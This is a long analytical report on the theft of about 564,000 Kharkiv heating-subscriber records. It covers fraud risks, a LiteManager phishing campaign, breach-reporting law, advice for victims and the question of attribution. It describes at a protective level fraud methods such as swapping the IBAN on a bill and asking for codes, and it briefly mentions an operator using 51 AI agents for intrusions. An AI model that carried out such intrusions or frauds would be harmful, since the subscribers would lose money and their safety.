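| Takeover of an online account | Dates and IP addresses of past logins | The password, and often a code from the owner's phone |
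| Payment from a victim's card | Nothing directly | The card details, and usually the owner's confirmation |
| Fuller profile of a person | A name and address to match | Another database covering the same person |
| Finding a particular person's home | A name and address | A reason to look for that person |

A false bill or refund offer is the most likely misuse, because the records contain most of the information needed to make one. Дунаев writes that databases like this one are most often used for calls from people posing as the heating or gas company. The main obstacle is reaching the victims, since the published list of stolen fields does not mention telephone numbers. A thief who has only addresses could put paper bills in letterboxes, but would need to print them and have someone in the city deliver them, which would suit a local gang better than a distant broker.

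Some payment services show the amount due to anyone who enters a utility account number. A thief could use this to put the customer's real debt on a false bill, even if the stolen file contains no balances, so a correct amount doesn't prove that a bill is genuine.

A bill also shows the company's bank account number (IBAN), which determines who receives the money. A forger can copy a real bill and change only the IBAN. Few people check it, because it is long and they have no reason to remember it.

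### The letters in DTEK's name

Attackers can demand payment of a false debt without any stolen customer data. On 29 October 2026, a group that CERT-UA, Ukraine's national incident response team, tracks as UAC-0050 sent phishing emails to state bodies in the name of DTEK Energo, part of the DTEK group. The emails, supposedly from the company's accountant, demanded payment for electricity and had a PDF attached with a payment link.

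The computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение (2026) describes what happened next in *Хакери атакують держустанови через фейкові листи від ДТЕК* ("Hackers attack state bodies through fake letters from DTEK"). The link downloaded an archive from an ordinary commercial cloud service. The archive contained a second, password-protected archive and a text file with the password. Criminals often lock archives because security software cannot easily scan the contents. The last file installed LiteManager, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely, and set it to start whenever the computer did.

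Antivirus software may not block such a program, since many companies use it for technical support. The attackers also hid their servers' addresses among many legitimate ones in its settings. Someone who followed the payment link and ran the file could therefore lose control of their computer without paying anything.

The campaign targeted offices rather than households, and no published evidence links it to CyberXero. The senders only had to name a familiar company and claim a plausible debt. Real account numbers would make such a letter more convincing, but keeping them secret would not prevent such letters. Anyone in Ukraine can receive a false energy bill, whether or not their record is in the stolen file.

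The purpose of such a message may also be unclear to the recipient. *Российские хакеры атакуют госучреждения* ("Russian hackers attack state institutions"; Ракурс, 2026) calls UAC-0050 a Russian group. Intrinsec's *From espionage to PsyOps* (2025) describes it as Russia-aligned and says that its spam campaigns in early 2025 were used for both financial gain and espionage. A recipient should respond the same way whether the aim is money or espionage.

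### Passwords, cards and older leaks

The stolen login file is of little help in taking over accounts, because it reportedly contains only dates and IP addresses. An IP address usually reveals the internet provider and a rough location, but not the exact address. If the file also shows which subscriber made each login, regular logins from Poland, for example, would suggest that a subscriber had left Ukraine and that their flat might be empty.

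A thief who wants passwords has better sources than the CyberXero data. *100+ Ukrainian Websites Hacked to Install Lunex Stealer with ClickFix Lure* (Waqas, 2026), published the day after SOCRadar's report, describes a separate campaign in which intruders altered more than 100 Ukrainian websites to show a fake version of the check that Cloudflare uses to tell people from bots. The fake check persuaded visitors to run a command on their own computer, a technique called ClickFix. The command installed Lunex Stealer, which takes passwords saved in the browser, cryptocurrency wallets and the tokens that keep people logged in.

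A stolen utility password may pose little danger by itself, since an online heating account mostly contains bills. The danger is greater if the owner uses the same password for email, because a thief could then reset the passwords for many other services.

The published list of stolen fields does not include the details needed for card fraud. A thief would still have to get the card number, expiry date and security code from the customer, and often a confirmation code sent by the bank. Knowing the customer's address and heating account makes it easier to ask for them. A caller can read out facts the customer recognizes, then ask for a code "to confirm" a refund when the code actually approves a payment.

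Дунаев also warns about faked voice and video calls that seem to come from friends. The advice is sensible, but nothing suggests that the heating company's database contains voice or video recordings, so scammers would have to get material for the fakes elsewhere.

A thief could find the missing telephone numbers in older leaks by matching names and addresses between the two databases. The customer data that DataSuckers claims to have taken from the grocery chain ATB would suit this well, because it supposedly includes both addresses and telephone numbers. If that disputed claim is true, the 7.9 million customers are perhaps a quarter of the people living in government-controlled Ukraine, and many households in Kharkiv probably include at least one of them.

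The matching would be imperfect because spellings of names differ and Kharkiv has renamed many streets since 2022. A shop may also have an old address for a customer, or none if the customer never ordered a delivery. But software can handle most spelling differences, and even if only one record in ten led to a working number, a fraudster could call more than 56,000 households.

### A winter in which people expect such messages

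False heating messages are particularly dangerous in Kharkiv because residents have good reason to expect real ones. In July, mayor Ihor Terekhov called the previous winter the hardest in the city's modern history and said the next would be no easier, according to *Міська влада Харкова безперервно продовжує роботу* ("Kharkiv's city authorities continue to work without interruption"), published by the local news site Харків Новини Онлайн (2026).

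The heating season began on time, but Russian strikes then hit two of Kharkiv's combined heat and power plants, CHP-5 and later CHP-3. CHP-5 had heated a large share of the city's homes. Гнатюк (2026), in *У Харкові відновлюють теплопостачання після ударів по ТЕЦ-5 і ТЕЦ-3* ("Kharkiv is restoring heat after strikes on CHP-5 and CHP-3"), reports that crews were still restoring heat to homes on 13 November. The city is installing smaller boiler plants and generating units to depend less on the big plants, but Russian forces target these too and hit one unit the day after it entered service.

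On 10 November, governor Oleh Syniehubov said that every thermal power plant and combined heat and power plant in Kharkiv region was damaged, some of them by Iskander ballistic missiles. He would not say how many people in Kharkiv had no heat, and officials gave no dates for restoring it, as Гнатюк and Токар (2026) report in *Усі ТЕЦ і ТЕС на Харківщині пошкоджені* ("All heat and power plants in Kharkiv region are damaged"). Terekhov also withheld dates, saying the enemy was watching his statements.

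This secrecy may well be necessary, but it helps fraudsters. A fraudster can tell residents that their building will have heat on Thursday, which is information officials will not give them, and they cannot easily check the claim against a public schedule. MediaPort, the local outlet that published both articles, also reported that water and sewerage tariffs in the city would rise on 1 January, so a message about a new tariff or a recalculated bill will seem normal for much of the winter.

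The standard advice is to hang up and call the company, but this is hardest to do when people most need to. *Не чекай на лінії* ("Don't wait on the line"; Харків Новини Онлайн, 2026) reported an early November warning from 1562, the city's round-the-clock dispatch service, that its phone lines were often overloaded when the heating came on. The city suggested using its apps or website instead. These are useful for reporting a cold radiator, but a question about a debt still has to go to the supplier.

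### Whether the address list has military value

No published evidence shows that Russian forces have obtained or used the heating records. The arguments about their military value are therefore inferences from the records' contents and from what intelligence services are known to seek.

The best argument for the stolen data's value is that if Russian intelligence already knew the name of an army officer or a defence engineer in Kharkiv, the list might supply a home address. SOCRadar's warning about combining names with addresses covers this risk as well as fraud. Pro-Russian groups already use personal data against individuals. *Pro-Kremlin hacktivists dox EU politicians, law enforcement* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the group NoName057(16) published the personal information of 18 prominent politicians and police officials, including Italy's foreign minister.

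Such information may have a buyer. CloudSEK's report on a different access broker refers to a documented pattern of Russian intelligence services obtaining access from criminals, and an address list would be a small addition to that trade.

The list would be much less useful for attacking the heating system. Power plants are large and fixed, and Russian forces hit CHP-5 and CHP-3 without any apparent need for customer data. The list could show roughly how many households each building contains, but a map and a count of floors would give a similar estimate. Officials are keeping secret which homes are currently cold and when the heat will return, and a subscriber list copied sometime before October does not contain that information.

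The known cases also suggest that Russian-speaking intruders in Ukraine look for live information. *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras* (2026) describes an operator who broke into a Ukrainian online shop, used it to relay attacks on government and military websites, and took control of 58 internet-connected cameras. CloudSEK noted that the methods of the broker it studied resembled those in a Dutch intelligence warning about Russian use of cameras to locate Ukrainian military equipment. Heating records may be much less current than camera footage, showing, for example, who paid for a flat three years ago.

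The list is of limited use even for finding individuals. It reportedly contains no occupations, so its user must already know the person's name. The account may be in a parent's name, and a soldier may be away from home most of the year. The list probably has little value for planning strikes and some value for finding particular people. For most subscribers, fraud is the greater danger. Being found is a greater danger for soldiers, investigators, judges and others whose safety depends on keeping their address private. Lasting access to the heating company's systems would be more useful to an army than the list, because it could show how the network was working from day to day.

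### A message with the right account number

Suppose a woman in Kharkiv receives a text message on 20 November with her correct name, address and heating account number. It says the company has recalculated her bill for the days when her radiators were cold and owes her 1,840 hryvnias. To receive the money, she must open a link and enter her card details by six that evening.

All three personal details could have come from the stolen records, so they show only that the sender has seen her customer record or one of her bills. Anyone who follows the news knows that radiators in Kharkiv have been cold. The sender could have invented the refund and the deadline, and may have got her telephone number from another leak.

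She can check the message without using anything in it. She can call the supplier at the number on an old paper bill. If the line is busy, she can try again the next day, since a real refund will not expire at six o'clock. She can also open her online account as she normally does. A genuine recalculation would usually appear as a credit on the next bill, and the company would not need her card details to make it.

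She can ask her neighbours whether the adjustment appears on their bills too. A real one should, because a strike that cuts off the heat usually affects the whole building. If they have received the same message, that doesn't show that it is genuine, because the thief probably has their records as well.

If the message had demanded payment, she could have compared its IBAN with the one on an old bill. Even if the debt was real, she could have paid it through her bank or the company's usual payment page instead of using the link.

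Checking two separate channels is safer than relying on one. When DTEK's Kyiv website was defaced in December, the company's own page linked to the hackers' Telegram channel. H.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news digest, reports in *Російські хакери атакували сайт «ДТЕК Київські електромережі»* ("Russian hackers attacked the DTEK Kyiv Electric Networks website") that DTEK sent customers to its chatbot and several apps instead, and told them not to send personal data in reply to messages from unofficial channels. A month earlier, according to the same digest, a hacked air-raid warning app had sent users false alerts.

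### What an affected person can do

Anyone with a district heating account in Kharkiv, including people who have moved away, should assume that their record is in the stolen file. Someone who has already responded to a suspicious message should start with the first step, and everyone else with the third.

1. Call the bank at once after giving away card details or a confirmation code, using the number on the back of the card, and ask it to block the card. A few minutes can matter here, while a police report can wait until the card is safe.
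2. Disconnect the computer or phone from the internet after opening a file from such a message, and have someone check it for remote-control programs. Change passwords from a different device, because an intruder may be able to see what the owner types on the first one.
3. Find an old heating bill and save the supplier's telephone number and IBAN. This takes a few minutes and makes later messages much easier to check.
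4. Change any password used for both a utility account and something else, starting with email and banking. Turn on two-step login where it is available, so that a password alone is not enough.
5. Tell the rest of the household, especially older relatives who answer the telephone. They need to know that a caller who reads out the right address and account number may still be a fraudster, and that nobody needs a code from a text message to send them a refund.
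6. Keep suspicious messages and note the sender's number and the time. Report fraud to the cyber police through their website or by calling 102. Reports that mention the heating account number are particularly useful, because several of them together could show that someone is using the stolen file.
7. Ask an employer, military unit or the police for advice if a known home address creates a personal danger. The right precautions depend on the threat, and changing passwords will not help with this one.

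Some of the damage is permanent. Nobody can make CyberXero return the records, and deleting one copy would not rule out others. People can replace a card or a password in a few minutes, but few can move house because of a data leak. The list will become less accurate as people move and accounts change owners, but many of its addresses will still be right in ten years.

The heating company could replace the account numbers. Half a million customers would have to update their saved payments, and some would certainly pay into the wrong account at first. But after the change, an old number in a message would show that the message was fraudulent.

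## Reporting the breach and what the authorities did

No Ukrainian authority is known to have commented publicly on CyberXero. Дунаев reported on 13 October that the country's cyber agencies had not done so. This evidence is weak, because Дунаев did not list the agencies and the technology press could easily have missed a short notice from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the parliamentary human rights commissioner or Kharkiv's city council.

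The victims may have said nothing to their customers simply because Ukraine's data protection law, as it stood in 2025, imposed no general duty on companies to tell customers that their data had been lost.

### What official silence can mean

Ukrainian agencies can do much about a breach without announcing it. Investigators and prosecutors control what anyone may disclose about an open criminal case. CERT-UA can warn an organization privately, and security teams commonly label such warnings under the Traffic Light Protocol, a shared set of rules on who may see a document. *Russian Cyber Operations*, a review of the first half of 2025 by the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine, is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may pass it on. A warning labelled TLP:RED is only for its recipients, so the heating company could have received one without outsiders knowing.

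According to the same review, SSSCIP asks online services to block malicious content, and they usually do so within a few hours. CERT-UA could have sent such a request to the company hosting CyberXero's server, but there is no evidence of whether it did. The Hacker News still described the campaign as ongoing on 12 October.

SSSCIP can also publish quickly when it chooses to. CERT-UA saw the first fake debt emails in DTEK's name on 29 October, and InternetUA had published SSSCIP's warning by the following evening. SSSCIP advised people to check debts only through a supplier's official app or verified website, and said this was especially important during Russian attacks on the energy system.

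That advice would have suited Kharkiv's heating subscribers just as well, and SSSCIP could have given it to them without naming the company. However, CERT-UA had found the DTEK emails itself, while SOCRadar held the evidence on CyberXero. The agency may have been waiting for confirmation, or another body may have been handling the case. It may also have decided that a warning would cause more alarm than it prevented. The published record offers little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

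A journalist or subscriber could ask the authorities what they did about the breach under Ukraine's 2011 law on access to public information, which normally gives public bodies five working days to answer. They can refuse to release restricted information and may take longer in wartime, but a refusal that cited an open investigation could still be informative.

### Who handles which part

CERT-UA helps victims contain an attack and recover from it. Дунаев tells organizations to contact CERT-UA if they suspect a break-in, and tells people to report fraud to the cyber police. CERT-UA does not arrest anyone, so a company that wants a criminal investigation also has to go to the police or the SBU.

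Whether the police or the SBU investigates depends mainly on the victim. Unauthorized interference with a computer system is a crime under Article 361 of the Criminal Code, and the National Police, which includes the cyber police, investigates ordinary cases. Under the 2017 law on the basic principles of cybersecurity, the SBU investigates attacks on state information resources and critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems that critical services depend on. The heating company's case could therefore go to the SBU and a shop's to the police, even if the same operator broke into both. Both agencies would then need the same evidence, since the folder SOCRadar found may hold all four victims' data.

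The human rights commissioner supervises the protection of personal data. The commissioner's office can inspect a company, order it to correct a violation and send a case to court for a fine, but it does not clean up networks or look for hackers.

SSSCIP and the ministries responsible for each sector share oversight of critical infrastructure, which covers facilities that the state has formally designated. Heat supply is one of the sectors, and a company with more than half a million subscriber records is an obvious candidate for designation. Its strictest reporting duties depend on whether it has been designated, which outsiders cannot confirm because the register is closed to the public. If the city owns the company, as is common for Ukrainian heating networks, the city council can also demand an explanation.

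Cybersecurity law No. 4336 of 2025 was meant to bring incident response closer to the victims. According to SSSCIP's review, written in 2025, the law provides for regional and sectoral response teams and turns CERT-UA from a government team into the national one, but most of this work still lay ahead. Official notices from 2026 refer to CERT-UA as the national team. It is unclear whether Kharkiv region or the heating sector had its own team when SOCRadar published.

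### What the state's monitoring covers

SSSCIP's State Cyber Protection Centre monitors state bodies' networks for suspicious activity. In the first half of 2026 it processed more than 141.5 million security events, which produced over 9,500 alerts and 248 incidents, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів* (2026) ("State Cyber Protection Centre handled 248 cyber incidents in the first half of the year"). That is about one incident for every 38 alerts.

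The 248 incidents include no known activity by CyberXero, because the period ended in June and the operator's earliest known activity dates from July. They come from one centre's monitoring, unlike the 3,137 incidents in Компьютерное Обозрение's *У першому півріччі CERT-UA зафіксувала 3137 кіберінцидентів* (2026) ("CERT-UA recorded 3,137 cyber incidents in the first half of the year"), which are CERT-UA's national count.

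A city heating company or a private shop is not a state body, so unless it had a separate arrangement with the centre, the centre's staff would not have been watching its network when the operator copied the data.

The centre also looks for weaknesses before attackers can use them. It audited 71 information systems at 13 sites and found 844 shortcomings, about twelve per system. It also scanned 85 organizations and found another 1,746 vulnerabilities. Of these, 44% were outdated or vulnerable components and 20% were configuration errors. SQL injection, the type of flaw CyberXero used against WordPress sites, was also common. The organizations had fixed a quarter of what the centre found.

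The centre can find an old component and recommend an update, but the owner has to install it. Three-quarters of the weaknesses were still unfixed at organizations that had received a list of them, and a shop that nobody has scanned does not have such a list.

### Who must be told, and how soon

The Ukrainian provisions in the table were in force in 2025. Parliament was still rewriting the data protection rules then, and regulations under law No. 4336 may since have added deadlines, so victims should check the current texts. The last three rows show European Union rules for comparison. GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and NIS2 is its directive on the cybersecurity of important services.

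| Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine: critical infrastructure operator to CERT-UA | Immediately, with no number of hours in the 2017 law | No specific fine in that law, though other laws may apply |
| Ukraine: any company to the human rights commissioner | No general duty to report a breach | Up to 17,000 hryvnias for poor protection that led to unlawful access |
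| Ukraine: any company to the people affected | No general duty | None for staying silent |
| EU: any company to the data protection authority, under GDPR | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU: any company to the people affected, under GDPR | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | The same |
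| EU: essential or important service to the national authority or response team, under NIS2 | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential services |

The 2010 law on personal data protection requires companies to keep data safe, and a failure that leads to unlawful access is an administrative offence. The fine falls on the responsible official or sole trader rather than the company. For a first offence the maximum was 17,000 hryvnias (roughly $400 at 2025 exchange rates), or about three kopecks for each of the 564,073 heating records.

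A fine that small is unlikely to change how a utility spends its money, and it gives managers little reason to hide a breach. They probably have more to fear from angry customers, or from a criminal investigation into how the data got out.

Under the 2010 law, subscribers can ask the heating company whether it holds their data and what the data contain, and the company has thirty days to answer. If the reply showed that the company keeps telephone numbers with addresses, subscribers would know that the stolen file might contain the numbers too, though the reply would not establish what the operator stole. SOCRadar's published findings do not establish whether the file contains telephone numbers.

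Parliament passed bill No. 8153, a replacement for the 2010 law, at first reading in November 2024. The bill follows GDPR closely, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches and much larger fines. A first reading approves only the general approach, and deputies can change much of a bill before the final vote. Even if they have since adopted it, its new duties would not normally apply to events before it took effect.

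In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving organizations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the authority, and requiring a report only when the risk to people is high. The Kharkiv data would probably still meet that threshold, because they include home addresses.

### The two orders of 2026

SSSCIP issued two orders in 2026 that are relevant to a breach like this one. One of them, Order No. 360 of 19 May, sets requirements for incident response teams' services. Компьютерное Обозрение reports that the order covers the steps from first analysis to full recovery, staff training and certification, and the minimum tools for monitoring and forensic work.

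The requirements apply to the teams, but state bodies, military formations and critical infrastructure operators can use them to judge a service they buy or a team they set up. If the heating company needed outside help in October, it could ask a bidder to show that it met the standard. The magazine's account does not mention private shops, but a shop owner could still use the order as a free checklist when choosing a contractor.

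Order No. 410 of 4 June sets out how organizations join a platform for exchanging data on incidents, attacks and threats. According to Компьютерное Обозрение, the platform receives and stores reports centrally and lets the bodies in the national response system share them quickly. To join, an organization applies, gets an electronic account and has its users identify themselves.

Those who can join include local authorities, critical infrastructure operators and others involved in cybersecurity. A heating company designated as critical infrastructure clearly qualifies, and one without that designation might qualify under the last category, which is vague. A small shop hardly fits, although a national retailer might if the state treats its food supply as critical. The magazine does not say that joining is compulsory, and SOCRadar's report came less than four months after the order was registered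 on 22 June, so the heating company may well not have joined by then.

CERT-UA also runs a platform for sharing technical signs of an intrusion, such as the addresses of attackers' servers. It had 373 connected users in the first half of 2026. Such a platform could distribute the address of CyberXero's server, and connected organizations could then search their logs for it, in some cases automatically. A company outside the platform would need someone to read SOCRadar's report and search its logs by hand.

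### The heating company's first week

Suppose an employee of the heating company reads about the theft at 9 a.m. on Monday 12 October. The article mentions a heating provider in Kharkiv. The company has good reason to think it is that provider, but no proof.

If the company is a designated operator, it should call CERT-UA that morning, because the 2017 law requires operators to report incidents immediately. It would gain nothing by waiting to settle whether an article counts as an incident, since it can report a suspicion and correct it later. It should also save its logs and contact the SBU, which can treat the theft as an attack on critical infrastructure.

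The company then needs a sample of the stolen file from SOCRadar to compare with its billing system. This may take time, since a thief could pose as the heating company and SOCRadar should check who is asking before it sends anyone's address. CERT-UA could speed this up by vouching for the company or collecting the sample itself.

If the sample matches, under the Ukrainian law of 2025 the company could finish the technical work without telling any subscribers, and it would have no general duty to report the breach to the commissioner. It could notify both voluntarily, and since the theft is already in the news, early notice would probably harm the company less than late notice.

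An EU heating company would now have several deadlines. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, a company may investigate briefly after a press report and becomes "aware" once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data. The matching sample would normally provide that certainty. An early warning under NIS2 would be due by three o'clock on Wednesday and the GDPR report by three o'clock on Friday.

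The company would not need all the details by then, since GDPR allows it to send information in stages. On Friday it might report the number of records, the types of data and what it had done so far, then add the date and method of the break-in weeks later.

It would also have to tell subscribers without undue delay, because the risk to some of them is high. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, GDPR permits an equally effective public announcement instead. A heating company might use its website, the local news and posters in stairwells, then add a note to the next bill for people who missed the announcement.

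### The same Monday at a small shop

SOCRadar did not name the victims, so the owner of a WordPress shop could not tell from the article whether her administration panel was among the 429 that were opened. Most owners would reasonably conclude that the news was about somebody else.

Suppose she checks anyway and on Wednesday finds an administrator account she did not create. She has no duty under the rules for critical infrastructure operators and no general duty to tell the commissioner or her customers. She can ask CERT-UA for help and report the crime to the cyber police, but there is no deadline for doing either.

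Her shortest deadline may come from a contract. Card companies generally require shops to report a suspected theft of card data at once to the bank or payment company that handles their payments. This applies even if she never stores card numbers. The payment company may also have staff who know how to look for this kind of theft.

In the EU, the GDPR reporting deadline would apply to her as it does to a large company. NIS2 probably would not apply, because it mostly exempts small businesses and its list of sectors does not include ordinary online shops. She would have to work out whether the intruder had opened customer records. GDPR counts unauthorized access as a breach even if nobody copied anything, so a data protection authority would worry about an administrator account that could view every order. If she found in the logs that the intruder had reached those orders, she would have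 72 hours from that discovery to report the breach. She might have no breach of personal data to report if the logs showed that the account had never been used.

GDPR may apply to her even though she is in Ukraine. It covers businesses outside the EU that offer goods to people inside it, so it would probably cover a shop that advertises delivery to Poland with prices in zloty. It probably would not cover a Kharkiv heating company with subscribers who have fled to Poland, because the company still supplies heat only in Kharkiv. The small shop could therefore have stricter duties to its customers than the utility, which has half a million records.

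### Where reporting breaks down

SOCRadar is a private company outside the Ukrainian response system, and it is not known whether it warned the four victims or CERT-UA before publishing. It had good reason to withhold the victims' names, because other criminals might have attacked a named company while the operator's web shells were still in place. But without the names, customers of the three undescribed organizations could not know that the theft concerned them, and neither could the organizations if nobody contacted them.

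SOCRadar published its public report on 6 October, and according to Дунаев, the Ukrainian technology sites DOU and dev.ua covered it in detail on 12 October. A Kharkiv manager who relied on the Ukrainian press could easily have lost six days in which to secure the network. CERT-UA could close much of this gap by passing on foreign reports the day they appear, and it may have done so in this case without outsiders knowing.

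A strict reporting deadline gets subscribers a faster warning, but only after the company has noticed the breach. If GDPR had applied in Kharkiv, the 72 hours would have started in October, when the company learned of the theft, perhaps months after the operator copied its database. Finding the theft depends on logs and on somebody reading them.

Wartime secrecy is a better reason to withhold some details than to withhold everything. A heating company should not publish a map of its network or reveal which systems are still vulnerable. Officials in Kharkiv already keep repair dates secret for similar reasons, and a company used to that may extend the habit to its customer database without much thought.

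Other Ukrainian companies have confirmed attacks during the war. SSSCIP's review describes a March 2025 attack on the state railway, Ukrzaliznytsia, which had to move ticket sales offline but kept its trains running. DTEK's Kyiv network company also confirmed the December attack on its website, although Antoniuk reports that it gave no technical details. Both attacks were too visible to deny, while the Kharkiv company did not face the same pressure to confirm an attack.

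A notice to subscribers could leave out almost everything of military interest. It could list the types of data in the stolen file, say roughly when the operator took it and whether it included telephone numbers, and explain how to check a bill. The operator already has the file, so telling subscribers what is in it would tell him nothing new. If investigators needed a few days to watch him without his knowing, they could ask the company to wait. That reason for delay was much weaker after SOCRadar published its report.

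## Judging whether the theft was crime or part of the war

The published evidence suggests that a criminal stole the data for money, and none of it shows that a Russian agency ordered the theft. The theft could still be connected to the war, because a broker can sell the same access to a ransomware crew, a fraudster or an intelligence service. Outsiders have almost no evidence about who, if anyone, bought the access.

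The break-in is a crime under Ukrainian law whether or not it was part of the war, but the distinction matters to the heating company because the risks differ. A fraudster with the subscriber list could steal from its customers, while a hostile army with access to its network might want to shut off the heat.

### The evidence for crime

SOCRadar's judgement that CyberXero is financially motivated deserves some weight because the company read the operator's files. The operation included servers for making money, and its global campaign targeted payment data. The confirmed victims outside Ukraine were in Poland, China and the Netherlands. Access to an online shop's administration panel would rarely give Russian intelligence services much useful information, even though they are interested in all three countries.

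Criminals regularly steal customer lists like the one of heating subscribers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Once inside a network, these intruders typically went straight to the databases to look for customer data. One of them, a French speaker, combined several stolen French datasets into a searchable service, including about 400,000 records from a telecoms or internet provider. A broker could use a list of 564,073 heating subscribers in a similar service for Ukraine.

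Criminals also break into energy companies, so an energy target is weak evidence of a state operation. According to Anthropic, the same collective's operators claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

Ordinary criminals also have a reason to choose Ukraine. Cybercriminals in Russia have traditionally left Russian victims alone, and often those in other former Soviet countries, to avoid trouble with the police at home. Since 2022 they have had little reason to fear such trouble for robbing a Ukrainian company. Recorded Future (2023), a threat intelligence company, listed shifts in criminals' targeting among the effects of the war. This explanation works only if the operator lives in Russia or somewhere equally safe, which SOCRadar has not established.

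The servers for making money show that the operator wanted to profit from the break-ins. A contractor for an intelligence service would want that too, so the servers are not evidence of who the customer was.

### The evidence for a link to the war

The best evidence for a link to the war is the choice of Ukrainian targets. The operator studied seven energy and utility companies and broke into the Kharkiv heating provider by hand, while automated software was breaking into hundreds of websites elsewhere with far less effort. These companies were odd targets for someone interested only in money, because Ukrainian utilities have little cash to spare for a ransom in wartime, and a ransomware crew would probably pay more for access to a mid-sized American manufacturer. Russian intelligence would value access to the utilities highly, because Russian forces try to disable them every winter.

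A criminal could still have chosen these targets for other reasons. A Russian speaker can understand most of a Ukrainian company's documents, and utilities hold unusually large customer databases. The operator may also have hoped to sell the data to a state but had no buyer yet. In that case, the war influenced the choice of targets even though no one in the Russian government knew about the operation.

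The timing fits either crime or war. July to October are the months before the heating season, when a military planner would want information about heating networks. July was also when the WordPress flaws used in the global campaign became public, which is reason enough for a criminal to start then.

The stolen data fit a state operation less well than the targets do. A military buyer would presumably want a heating company's plant and repair records, but the published findings mention only a login log and customer records, whose addresses have limited military value. SOCRadar may have left more sensitive files out of its public report, so a fuller inventory could change this assessment.

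### What Russian-language traces can show

SOCRadar's *Operation Talked* (2026) gives more detail on language evidence from another case. It describes an operator who left 8,436 files on an open server and whom the company links to Russia with 85% confidence. Part of the evidence is that the operator repeatedly typed commands with the keyboard still set to Russian, so "cd", which changes folders, came out as "св", and "ls", which lists files, came out as "ды". A person can hide an internet address with a VPN, but such slips are hard to avoid during months of fast typing.

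The second mistake is more informative. Typing "ls" on a standard Ukrainian layout would produce "ді", so the operator was using a Russian layout. But many Ukrainians also have a Russian layout installed, as do many people in Kazakhstan, Latvia or Israel who grew up speaking Russian.

The Talked operator also had a working key for Netlas, which searches for internet-connected devices and requires its users to have a Russian phone number and bank card. The main server was in Moscow, with a provider that makes similar identity checks. These are better signs of a tie to Russia than language is, although criminals trade accounts registered in other people's names. The press reports on CyberXero include no comparable evidence.

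CyberXero's hours of activity would not distinguish an operator in Kharkiv from one in Moscow either. Investigators often compare the times in a log with office hours or evenings in a suspected country, but Ukraine and Moscow share the same time in summer, and all of CyberXero's known activity before SOCRadar's report falls between July and early October.

Even proof that the operator lives in Russia would not show whether they work for the state. Criminals and intelligence officers both live there, and they use many of the same tools. CISA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure* lists tools used by Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They include Masscan and Nmap, which anyone can download to find machines on a network, and WPScan, a free scanner for WordPress sites. In 2024 the FBI also assessed that the unit relied on known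 cybercriminals. An attack on WordPress sites with free tools could therefore be the work of either a criminal or an intelligence officer.

For decades, investigators treated sophisticated operations as a sign of state backing and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide because it found a lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator all running campaigns that would recently have required skilled teams. CyberXero's use of 51 AI agents is therefore weak evidence of who paid for them.

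### One server, two explanations

The access broker that CloudSEK described in August 2026 shows how crime and espionage can mix, and how two competent companies can disagree about what one operator mainly does. CloudSEK's broker and SOCRadar's Talked operator used the same infrastructure. Both companies published the same addresses for the main server and a second one, and the same digital fingerprint for a program that controlled victims' machines.

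CloudSEK concluded with high confidence that the operator was a Russian-speaking access broker. He broke into networks in more than a dozen countries, took passwords and administrator rights, and then stopped. The directory contained no encryption software, ransom demands or site for publishing stolen data.

Ransomware groups later claimed several of the same victims. RansomHouse listed Greater Pittsburgh Orthopaedic Associates, an American healthcare provider, on its leak site. In January 2026 the operator forged a login credential valid for ten years at Martec Marine, an Italian supplier of safety systems for ships, and the group Tengu claimed the company in February. The claims came from different groups, weeks after the operator's own break-ins, as one would expect if he was selling to several customers.

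Late in the period that CloudSEK studied, he also began collecting data from Ukrainian defence and aerospace organizations. He stole source code and took images from cameras and hundreds of screenshots from exposed remote desktops. The target lists included companies that generate energy. CloudSEK judged with moderate-to-high confidence that this was intelligence collection for a state, but could not tell whether a Russian service had given him the task, hired him as a contractor, or bought the results afterwards.

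SOCRadar gave the Ukrainian side much more prominence and called the whole operation an espionage campaign. It counted nine Ukrainian defence, aerospace and aviation victims, and on 26 July the operator was still connected to a Ukrainian railway logistics company. SOCRadar also found scanning or attacks against more than 1.1 million other targets, but its account does not mention the ransomware claims that are central to CloudSEK's.

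Those claims make CloudSEK's explanation the more convincing one. An intelligence service could in theory sell access to ransomware groups as cover, but repeated sales to different groups look like a business. SOCRadar's 85% figure is for the link to Russia. Only the work against Ukrainian targets helps much in judging motive, because most of the evidence behind the figure (the typing mistakes, the Russian-language code, the Netlas key and the Moscow server) would fit a Russian criminal just as well.

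SOCRadar's reasoning about the railway company raises the question of whether the Kharkiv theft was also espionage. The railway company's attacker explored its server by hand and copied its databases, which SOCRadar considered more consistent with espionage than with financial crime. CyberXero's operator also worked by hand against a Ukrainian infrastructure company and took its database, but SOCRadar called him financially motivated. The payment data and the servers used to make money may well justify treating the cases differently. The different conclusions at least show that SOCRadar does not assume every Russian speaker who attacks Ukraine is a spy.

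No published evidence shows that CyberXero and this broker are the same person. The server address that SOCRadar gave for CyberXero is not among the indicators in either account of the broker. Both had tools for wp2shell, but so did a great many other attackers by late July. CloudSEK's case is useful as a precedent because it shows that a broker with real criminal customers can also supply a state. An investigator who stops after finding the criminal customers will miss the state's involvement.

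A break-in at an ordinary shop can be part of military espionage. *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras* describes a case in which an operator hacked 58 cameras. Much of the operator's software, however, was for taking over a Ukrainian online shop. An owner who discovered only the shop break-in would naturally have suspected a card thief.

### How operations linked to the Russian state compare

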